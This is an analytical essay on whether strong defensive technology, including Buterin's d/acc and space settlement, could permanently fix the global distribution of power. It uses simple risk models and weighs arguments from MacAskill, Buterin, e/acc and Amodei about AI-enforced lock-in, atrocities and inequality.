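Suppose ten powers control all of the world's resources, and the largest holds 40%. While conquest is possible, that share can change quickly. The largest power might conquer a neighbor, or the others might join forces and break it up, as a coalition of European states did to Napoleon's empire. Strong defense prevents both, so it stops the largest power from taking over the world but also guarantees that power its 40%. It protects a dictator who holds 3% in the same way.

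The shares therefore depend on when defense becomes strong. In the earlier model of two developers whose growth keeps speeding up, the leader holds about 73% of the combined total in year 5 and 97% in year 13. If conquest stopped working in year 5, the follower would keep more than a quarter of the total. If it stopped working in year 13, the follower would be safe but have only about 3%. Someone who wants a multipolar world has a reason to want strong defenses before the leader pulls away, and to spread technology at the same time.

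### How long a balance could last

Suppose each of the ten powers has a 0.5% chance each year of falling to a conqueror. As in the window model, the chance that one power still stands after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly risk. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen, is ln 2 ÷ *r*, or about 139 years. The chance that all ten still stand is e^(−10*rt*), which after 1,000 years is e^(−50), or practically zero.

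If better defenses cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.005% a year, the half-life would rise to about 13,900 years, and the chance that all ten survive for 1,000 years would be e^(−0.5), or about 61%. No group of ten states has ever lasted that long together. But even at this risk, almost no power would survive a million years, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk to each power | Half-life | All ten survive 1,000 years | All ten survive a million years |
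|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 0.005% | 13,900 years | 61% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million years | over 99.99% | 99% |

Good defense can therefore fix the distribution of power for many human lifetimes, but making it nearly permanent requires a risk of conquest very close to zero. The model probably also overstates how long the balance would last, because it treats conquests as independent events. A power that conquers one neighbor has more resources to use against the rest.

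However, uncertainty about the true risk strengthens MacAskill's argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that strong defense reduces the risk to 0.005% and a 10% chance that it reduces the risk to one in a billion. The chance that all ten powers survive a million years is then about 10%, almost entirely because of the second possibility. Even people who doubt that perfect defense is achievable should take a permanent balance seriously, unless they are almost certain that it is not.

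### Staying in power long enough to stay longer

The risk also doesn't have to start near zero if it keeps falling. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40.

If they have a 5% chance of losing power in each of these periods, their risk over the first 10 years is about 0.5% a year, the same risk that gave the ten powers a half-life of 139 years. If that yearly risk stayed constant, they would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But each period is twice as long as the one before, so ten periods cover more than 10,000 years, and the chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of surviving seventeen periods, which cover 1.3 million years, is about 42%. If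 the risk per period also halved each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of staying in power forever would be about 90%.

These figures depend entirely on leaders continuing to strengthen their hold on power, which many rulers have failed to do despite strong reasons to try. MacAskill claims that AI would make this much easier, so the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever. He suggests that the framers of the American constitution may already have passed it without knowing. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds those values into its AI.

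Several powers could use a similar method together. MacAskill thinks two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it. Each side would have to verify what the other's machines were designed to do, which nobody can yet do reliably.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives a good reason for caution about such treaties. In 2015 a programming contest asked people to write inspection software that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat on a nuclear disarmament agreement. The winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. A treaty meant to last forever would give both sides a long time to look for tricks like this.

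### Inventions that bring attack back

Strong defenses have never stayed strong. MacAskill mentions castles and trench warfare, which attackers eventually learned to overcome.

Distance has failed as a defense too. According to Assadi, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good farmland on the large continents because farming fed more people from the same land. The Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean, were safe from this competition while nobody could sail that far. They kept their way of life for thousands of years after farming had spread elsewhere, without having to outfight anyone. The sea stopped protecting them once shipbuilders improved their designs.

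A lasting balance therefore depends on how many inventions that could restore the attacker's advantage are still to come. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that defense survives them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This figure is the same whether the ten arrive over 30 years or 3,000. If a continuing program like d/acc developed protection before each one arrived, and this cut the 20% to 2%, the chance would rise to 82%. So the more reliably d/acc works, the more likely it is to produce a lasting balance.

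This only produces permanence if inventions eventually run out. MacAskill thinks they might, and calls the point at which people have discovered nearly every important technology "technological maturity". In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an explosion of AI-driven progress starts within ten years. In that case, many of the remaining inventions could arrive in quick succession. Assadi considers it unclear whether the final set of technologies would favor defense. If it favored attack, a balance that had held for centuries would end.

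### Holding on to the stars

MacAskill's most concrete route to lasting defense is space settlement. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Settlement could happen soon after a great advance in AI. Small probes carrying AI and tiny robots could build industry wherever they landed. Sending one to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would use only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

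How people divided the stars would then determine who held power for a very long time. A first-come, first-served rule would give nearly everything to the groups with the most power at the time, and an auction would give it to the richest. A court or assembly could divide the stars on some principle instead, but a mistake in that principle would be just as hard to correct.

Wiblin describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge which supports the idea that defense is easy in space, at least between galaxies. Millidge imagines a war between two neighboring galaxies, each controlled by one civilization that has invented everything useful. The attacker's best weapon is a huge number of lasers firing together. They could deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart within milliseconds, and nobody could see the beam coming. But the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, so the attacker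 sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

Projectiles could steer toward such a habitat, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive about 250,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender would have that long to push them slightly off course with lasers, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would do worse, because they would have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

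This applies to a civilization that has spread out, kept moving and prepared for war. People on Earth have done none of these things, and a civilization still living around a few predictable stars could lose everything to one surprise attack. The analysis also relies on known physics.

It is weaker evidence about neighboring star systems, which are what MacAskill discusses. The nearest stars are about four light-years apart. Over that distance, a projectile at 90% of the speed of light would give the defender about five months of warning, and one at 99% would give about two weeks. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagrees with Wiblin, arguing that deterrence fails in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. If he is right about nearby stars, a galaxy with many owners would not stay divided, although a galaxy with a single owner might be very hard to take from outside.

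Having many independent owners creates another danger, because some weapons destroy everything without capturing anything. The forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light. If each of 100,000 independent star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off such a disaster, the total risk would be about 0.01% a year. At that rate, the galaxy's civilization would have an even chance of being destroyed within about 6,900 years.

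Lukas, replying to the post, doubted that self-replicating machines would end a galactic civilization. He also thought that interstellar travel is slow and difficult enough for very capable AI to arrive first and find solutions, such as AI monitors that travel with settlers and stop them from doing anything catastrophic. The monitors could work, but they would create a different kind of lock-in, because every settlement would live under rules that somebody chose before the ships left.

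### Protecting people and protecting holdings

Most of d/acc's technologies would not stop a conquest. A state with clean air and vaccines can still lose a war to tanks and aircraft. MacAskill's argument depends on territory and resources being hard to take, whereas Buterin mostly wants to protect people from harm.

The two overlap, because some of the tools that protect people also help whoever governs them.

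| Technology | Protects people from | Makes territory harder to take? | Makes a ruler harder to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air and vaccines | Disease | Hardly, unless the attacker would use a disease | Hardly |
| Secure software | Theft, spying, power cuts | Somewhat, by protecting weapons and power grids from sabotage | Yes, if it guards police records and machines |
| Encryption | Eavesdropping | A little, by hiding military plans | Both ways, since it hides opponents as well as officials |
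| Food stores and batteries | Shortages | Yes, against a siege or blockade | Depends on who hands out the food |
| Cheap defensive drones and sensors | Invasion | Yes | Yes, if the ruler controls them |
| Settlements on other planets | A disaster on Earth | Possibly, because of distance | Unclear |

Defensive drones come closest to meeting MacAskill's condition on Earth, but d/acc would only add to the protection nuclear weapons already provide. No country has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. Outright conquest of any recognized state has also been rare since 1945. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within seven months. By the most direct measure, then, the world has already moved a long way toward the condition without d/acc.

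Food stores and local energy supplies make a country much less vulnerable to sanctions, which put pressure on a government by cutting off its trade. Stores that save a village during a war would also help a dictator ignore foreign demands to release prisoners. If households and towns held the supplies, as Buterin proposes, the dictator would have less control over who eats.

### How shares could still change

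Stopping conquest has not frozen the distribution of power so far. The Soviet Union broke apart in 1991 without being invaded, when it had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads. Power can also shift through trade, growth, migration, persuasion and revolt, so a balance would become permanent only if these mostly stopped too.

**Trade.** D/acc's defenses would not stop a power from selling or giving away its territory, as Russia did when it sold Alaska to the United States for $7.2 million in 1867. MacAskill expects the owners of star systems to trade with and give gifts to one another, but thinks the final shares would still depend heavily on the starting ones. A group that starts with almost nothing would have little to trade.

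**Growth.** China's share of world output rose from about 2% in 1980 to about 17% in the early 2020s without any conquests. If a power with 5% of world output grew by 3% a year while everyone else grew by 1%, it would produce half of the total after about 150 years. Strong defense would help it, since its rivals could not stop its growth with a war. But once somebody owns every star system and new inventions have stopped, a power can no longer increase its share much except by buying from others.

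A reader of MacAskill's summary objected that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values would compete, and natural selection would keep changing the outcome. This is true where winners can take resources from losers, but where nobody can, a slow-growing community keeps its share however badly it competes. Assadi makes this point about defense generally, arguing that communities safe from their competitors can ignore them.

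Assadi adds that a group might have to compete hard at first, and put off using its resources for what it values, to reach that safe position with a large share. The groups with the largest fixed shares could then be those most willing to wait, whatever their values.

**Migration.** Rulers lose power when their people leave. About 3.5 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The sensors and drones that stop an army from entering a country could also stop citizens from leaving, so physical defense might directly remove this check on rulers. Clean air and vaccines might help keep borders open, because governments would have less reason to shut them during an epidemic. AI could also weaken the check, since a ruler whose machines do all the work loses much less when workers leave.

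Even where defenses keep armies out, ideas can still cross borders and persuade people. Community Notes wouldn't prevent this, because they add a note to a post but leave it up. An AI assistant that warns its owner about manipulation is riskier, because if it treated every unfamiliar argument as an attack, people would become harder to persuade of anything, including that their government is unjust. A government could also describe foreign ideas as an attack and use the same tools to block them.

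MacAskill is more concerned about technologies outside d/acc. He expects that people will be able to edit their own beliefs and desires, so a religious believer could choose never to doubt again. Parents and companies might also choose the values of the children and AI systems they create. He cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If each generation could copy its opinions into the next, moral progress might stop even without a dictator.

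To put down a revolt, governments have usually needed soldiers willing to follow orders against their own people. In August 1991, officials who wanted to save the Soviet Union attempted a coup, which collapsed within days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government whose police and soldiers were machines wouldn't face such refusals.

MacAskill describes how a government could set this up. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it, then gives that AI control over the police and military machines. It stores copies in several places so nobody can destroy them all. It periodically loads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted from their purpose. A single country could do this within its own borders, and if strong defense kept other countries out, the arrangement might never end.

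In MacAskill's worst example, Stalin in the 1950s trains an AI to imitate his personality, and copies of it fill the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill thinks a later dictator might not need to watch anyone, because most of the population would be artificial beings designed to be loyal.

d/acc's tools could do the most harm through this channel. Rebels and foreign spies might hope to hack the machines that keep such a government in power, but secure hardware and formally verified software would protect those machines too. Clean air would make no difference, and encryption would still help the rebels organize.

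Who controls the machines would then matter more than how secure they are. Buterin's condition that local authorities run physical security would make a national coup much harder. It would also give each local authority machines that obey it, so a president would find it much harder to overrule a governor the way Eisenhower did in Arkansas.

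## Whether proponents see a fixed balance as a goal or a danger

MacAskill left open whether a permanent balance of power would be good, and Buterin does not seem to have answered the question directly in his essays, interviews or statements from 2026. He has said much more about the opposite outcome, permanent rule over everyone by a single center of power. His reasons for fearing that outcome are the best guide to what he would want to last.

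### What Buterin fears and what he wants instead

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin warned that putting all power over AI into one organization could create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape", because it would control the Earth and everywhere its ships could reach. He gave the example of Russia, where he was born, and where he said police let a protest happen, identify the protesters with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors at night days or weeks later. Wiblin suggested that he trusted authority more than Buterin did because he grew up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government.

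Buterin thinks people other than libertarians also fear a single winner. Many people might accept their own government taking over the world, but few would accept one chosen at random from the major governments. Countries therefore have the same reason as individuals to oppose a single winner.

*Balance of power* presents a balance of power as a goal. Buterin describes d/acc there as a way to make the world safe for multipolarity, and he proposes that everyone may be impactful but nobody may be hegemonic. One example is Lido, which pools the deposits people make to help secure Ethereum. It held about a quarter of all such deposits, and anyone who controlled a third could stall the network. He thought Lido worried people less than a single company of that size would, because many separate operators run it and its depositors can resist its decisions, but he still didn't want it to control all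 the deposits.

In November 2026 Buterin added a moral argument based on a principle he praised in Scott Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A plan to win because "we are the good guys" fails this test, since both sides in a typical conflict may sincerely believe it. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects that if several safety-minded laboratories followed such a plan, each would come to see the others as threats and trust fewer and fewer people. A rule against hegemony avoids this problem because everyone can follow it at the same time.

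These arguments don't settle how long a balance should last. In the interview, he worried that a world of many competing AIs would be unstable, but he did not raise the possibility that it might never change.

### Many powers, the same powers or the same shares

A lasting balance could preserve a world with several independent powers, the particular powers in it, or the share that each one holds. Preserving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept their own gains roughly even by dividing up Poland. After the third partition, Europe still had many powers, but Poland was not a state again until 1918.

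The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fixes which countries count as nuclear-weapon states, but not their relative power. It recognizes only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Since it began, China's share of world output has grown greatly and Britain's has shrunk, but the treaty still recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states.

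Buterin's arguments support having many powers, but not a fixed balance among them. A world of ten powers would satisfy his rule against hegemony even if none of them existed today, and the rule doesn't protect the largest power's share. His proposals for spreading technology would work against a fixed distribution. Suppose the largest of ten powers has 40% of the world's resources, the other nine split the rest equally, and diffusion closes 2% of each power's remaining gap from the average every year. The largest power's share would fall to about 25% after 35 years and 14% after a century. Open designs would also help newcomers, such as a breakaway region, get abilities that only established powers had, so the list of powers could change too.

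Diffusion spreads knowledge but not land, so it would do little to change who owns oil fields or, in MacAskill's example, star systems. Buterin also accepts one fixed list, that of nuclear-armed states. He counts non-proliferation as a success, and told 80,000 Hours that the controls worked because they were intrusive but limited to a single purpose. He seems willing to keep a technology within a fixed group of countries when spreading it would let more governments destroy cities.

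The table compares his position with those of his main opponents. Few of them have written about d/acc itself, so some entries apply their general views to it.

| | Should many powers last? | Should they be the same powers? | Should they keep the same shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Yes | Apparently not, except for nuclear weapons | No, control should spread |
| e/acc | Only if competition produces them | No | No |
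| Left critics of global inequality | Yes | Not necessarily | No, wealth should move to poorer countries |
| Supporters of world government | Not as separate military powers | Countries could survive under it | Depends on who governs |
| Supporters of a leading country or alliance | Yes, but with one clearly ahead | The leader should last | The leader should stay ahead |

### Why a lasting balance could be good

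Many independent governments are very unlikely to all become permanent tyrannies. If each government has a 20% chance of becoming one, a single world government carries a 20% chance that everyone lives under tyranny forever. With ten independent governments, the chance that all ten become tyrannies is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

If the ten have equal populations, however, the expected share of people living under tyranny is 20% in both cases, and there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten becomes a permanent tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst case will strongly prefer ten governments, but counting only the expected number of victims gives no reason to prefer either, unless the two cases differ in other ways.

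One such difference is who tends to win. MacAskill argued in his Forethought essay that someone who becomes a world dictator is more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. If so, 20% is too low for a world government seized by force. On the other hand, the ten governments may not be independent. If they all buy their police machines from the same company, one hidden flaw or disloyal design could affect all of them.

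Separate governments can also try different things and copy what works. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, which let people elsewhere see that the predicted disasters didn't happen. A world government that made the wrong choice would have no such neighbor to learn from. MacAskill makes the related point that it would also have no competitors to push it to change. But a secure government can refuse to copy anyone. Switzerland had plenty of neighbors to learn from, but it gave women the vote 78 years after New Zealand did.

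People can leave a bad government only if another one exists. In the example with ten governments, if half of the people under tyranny could move to free countries, the expected share living under tyranny would fall from 20% to 10%. Buterin's own instinct is to leave. In the interview he discussed *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a future where uploaded human minds multiply until they have no spare time or resources. Buterin said that in such a world he might board a spacecraft, travel at 99% of the speed of light and try to stay on the frontier. That would be possible only while there was a frontier, because if every star had a permanent owner, he would need someone's permission to land.

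MacAskill also thinks that a dictatorship loses gains from trade between moral views. Suppose one country cares most about saving forests, and its neighbor cares most about ending cruelty to farm animals. The first can agree to tighten its farming rules if the second leaves a forest standing, and both will think the world has improved. A dictator who ruled both countries wouldn't need to bargain with people who disagreed. Strong defense could make such deals fairer, because neither side could threaten to invade if it didn't like the terms.

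But a government can still threaten people it already controls. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany more than 3 billion marks to release about 33,000 political prisoners. The payments freed people no army could safely have rescued, but also gave the dictatorship a reason to keep arresting people.

### Unjust holdings and poor countries

A lasting balance would protect stolen property as well as legitimate property. If conquest had become impossible at the end of 2013, Ukraine would have kept all its territory, but if it had become impossible at the end of 2024, Russia would have kept the roughly one-fifth of Ukraine it occupied.

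This exposes a gap in one of Buterin's favorite ideas, the "asymmetric weapon". In his reply to Alexander, he quoted an older essay in which Alexander uses the term for logical debate, because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for good and bad people. Defensive technology favors builders over destroyers, but it protects just and unjust owners equally, as a wall protects a thief who is inside it.

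Left critics of global inequality would add that protecting poor countries from conquest isn't enough. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew describes anticolonial leaders who thought their countries would still be dominated after legal independence unless the world economy changed too. In 1974, developing countries won a United Nations declaration on a New International Economic Order, which called for fairer prices for raw materials, transfers of technology and control over foreign companies. Rich countries largely ignored it, and they would have even less reason to make concessions if nobody could attack them.

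Buterin can answer part of this. His proposals to require companies to share what they know would transfer technology, and he objects to rich countries keeping the gains from AI. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argued that national plans for sharing wealth could leave most people elsewhere without any legally binding claim. He can also point out that conquest has rarely moved wealth from the rich to the poor, so ending it would not remove a tool the poor were using. His proposals do much less about land, debts and mines.

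### Atrocities and shared problems

An unbeatable defense would also keep out foreign armies that could stop a regime from killing its own people. MacAskill cites the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975, as a regime that tried to purge every rival idea. They killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people. Their rule ended because Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital within about two weeks. With good enough defenses, the regime might have continued killing for years.

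Defenders of a lasting balance can reply that such rescues are rare. Vietnam invaded mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its border villages, and its troops stayed for about ten years. In 1994, outside powers could have intervened fairly easily against the genocide in Rwanda and mostly chose not to. Wars of conquest have killed far more people than humanitarian invasions have saved. This is a strong reply about the past but a weaker one about a permanent regime, because a rescue that is unlikely in any one year may become likely over centuries.

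Supporters of world government think somebody should have the legal power to intervene. Albert Einstein proposed in 1945 that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union give their military strength to a world government, which could also act in countries where a minority was oppressing the majority. He admitted fearing that such a government could become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a newer reason for a similar conclusion.

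Buterin objects that a powerful institution would not stick to its original purpose. He told 80,000 Hours that a body able to stop everyone from building superintelligence would need great power, because technology one step below superintelligence could earn trillions of dollars. Other groups would try to take over the body and use it to ban things they disliked, such as genetic changes that make people more intelligent. It might eventually stop economic growth everywhere. He prefers institutions with narrow tasks and noted that countries were willing to join the United Nations partly because its founders made it weak.

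A weak institution can handle some shared problems. The Montreal Protocol had no world police force, but its members agreed to stop trading the restricted chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive. This pressure works only on countries that need to trade. Local food, energy and manufacturing, which d/acc encourages, would make it easier for a country to stay out. A d/acc world might therefore manage problems that need only most countries to cooperate, but fail at problems where a single holdout can do the damage.

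### Competition without conquest

In the interview, Wiblin told Buterin that e/acc supporters would likely have a different objection: society already blocks too much, and a philosophy that ranks technologies gives people another reason to block whatever is happening now. Buterin said this was fair, but he also saw the opposite risk of relabeling.

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) would have more to object to in a permanent balance. The movement's founders see competition as the process that leads to better ways of using energy, and a community that nobody can displace can use its resources badly forever. They would probably think that the community's safety had removed its main reason to improve.

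Conquest has been rare since 1945, yet world output per person has grown more than fourfold. Firms went bankrupt, industries moved and countries rose without annexation. Buterin wants this kind of competition too. But it has depended on trade, open markets and new inventions, so the reply works only if those continue once defense is strong, because a secure country that closed its markets would face little military or economic pressure.

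### A lead for one country or alliance

Def/acc doesn't rule out a hegemon, so its supporters can consistently want one country or alliance to stay ahead. The possibility of a lasting balance gives them a good argument for this. If strong defense is going to freeze the distribution of power, it matters a great deal who is ahead when that happens, and they would prefer that democracies were.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described such a plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), though without using the def/acc label. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries. It would use its military advantage to deter rivals and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

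Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he was very skeptical of choosing one player and trusting it to remain both good and dominant. MacAskill explains that even a good leader might not step back, because anyone in power can always argue that giving it up would be reckless when a fascist movement might take over later. A fascist could use the same argument about democrats.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is evidence for both sides. The United States did not use it to conquer the world, which suggests that a democracy can hold a huge advantage without becoming a tyrant. It also offered in 1946, under the Baruch Plan, to give up its bombs to an international system, but only after controls on other countries were working. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built thousands of weapons.

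Alexander's position is closer to Buterin's than their argument suggests. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply, in which his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. His second choice is a pause among the companies that care most about making AI safe, though he accepts Buterin's point that these companies might fail to agree. Alexander and Buterin would both prefer a pause that applies to everyone, but they disagree about whether careful people should try to be in front if they can't get one.

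### Ways to keep shares open to change

Someone who wants the world to keep many powers, without fixing which ones or how much power each holds, could design defenses for that purpose, but every available option makes someone less safe.

The simplest approach is to develop protection for people before protection for territory. Vaccines, clean air and personal encryption save lives but do little to help a dictator close his borders or keep his neighbors out. But a small democracy next to an aggressive empire needs drones and sensors more urgently than air filters, and this approach would make it easier to invade.

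Another possibility is to make defense strong but not unbeatable. In the ten-power example, where the largest has 40% of the world's resources and the others have about 6.7% each, an attacker that needs 7.5 times the defender's resources would need half of the total to conquer one of the smaller powers. The largest power couldn't do it alone. If one of the smaller powers began a genocide, the other eight small powers together would have 53% and could stop it without the largest power's help.

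But the largest power and two allies would also have 53%, and they could conquer a small neighbor for much worse reasons. If the attacker needed 12 times the defender's resources, an attack would require 80% of the world's total, or the largest power and at least six others. That would make both conquest and rescue much harder, and the largest power could block any rescue by refusing to join. Neither level of defense would let anyone stop an atrocity by the largest power, because the other nine together have only 1.5 times its resources. Nobody can set the ratio this precisely anyway, since it depends on which inventions work.

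Time limits are a third option. People could lease star systems for a thousand years instead of owning them, or write treaties that expire unless their members renew them. But a landlord has to be able to evict a tenant who won't leave, and strong defense makes that impossible. To make eviction possible, the defenses could include a lock, like the one Buterin proposed for AI chips, that shuts the defenses down without regular outside approval. Whoever gave the approval could then switch off a country's defenses just before an attack.

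Shared control can also entrench a group. EconoTimes reports that Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would split a powerful AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, among several jurisdictions so that no organization had them all. This would make it harder for one government to take the model, but the first holders might stay in control permanently. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, for example, have had a veto since 1945, while India, which has more people than any of them, still has none. Rotating the holders would prevent this, but each handover would give someone another chance to copy a piece of the weights.

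An agreement among the ten powers could also divide votes, or income from space, according to where people choose to live, so a government that treated people badly would lose influence as they left. The United States does something similar when it redistributes the 435 seats in its House of Representatives among the states after each ten-yearly census. After the 2020 census, Texas gained two seats, and California and New York each lost one. The agreement would need an honest count, and governments would have a reason to invent residents or stop real ones from leaving. It would also need fairly open borders, which would make it harder to keep out spies, saboteurs and epidemics.
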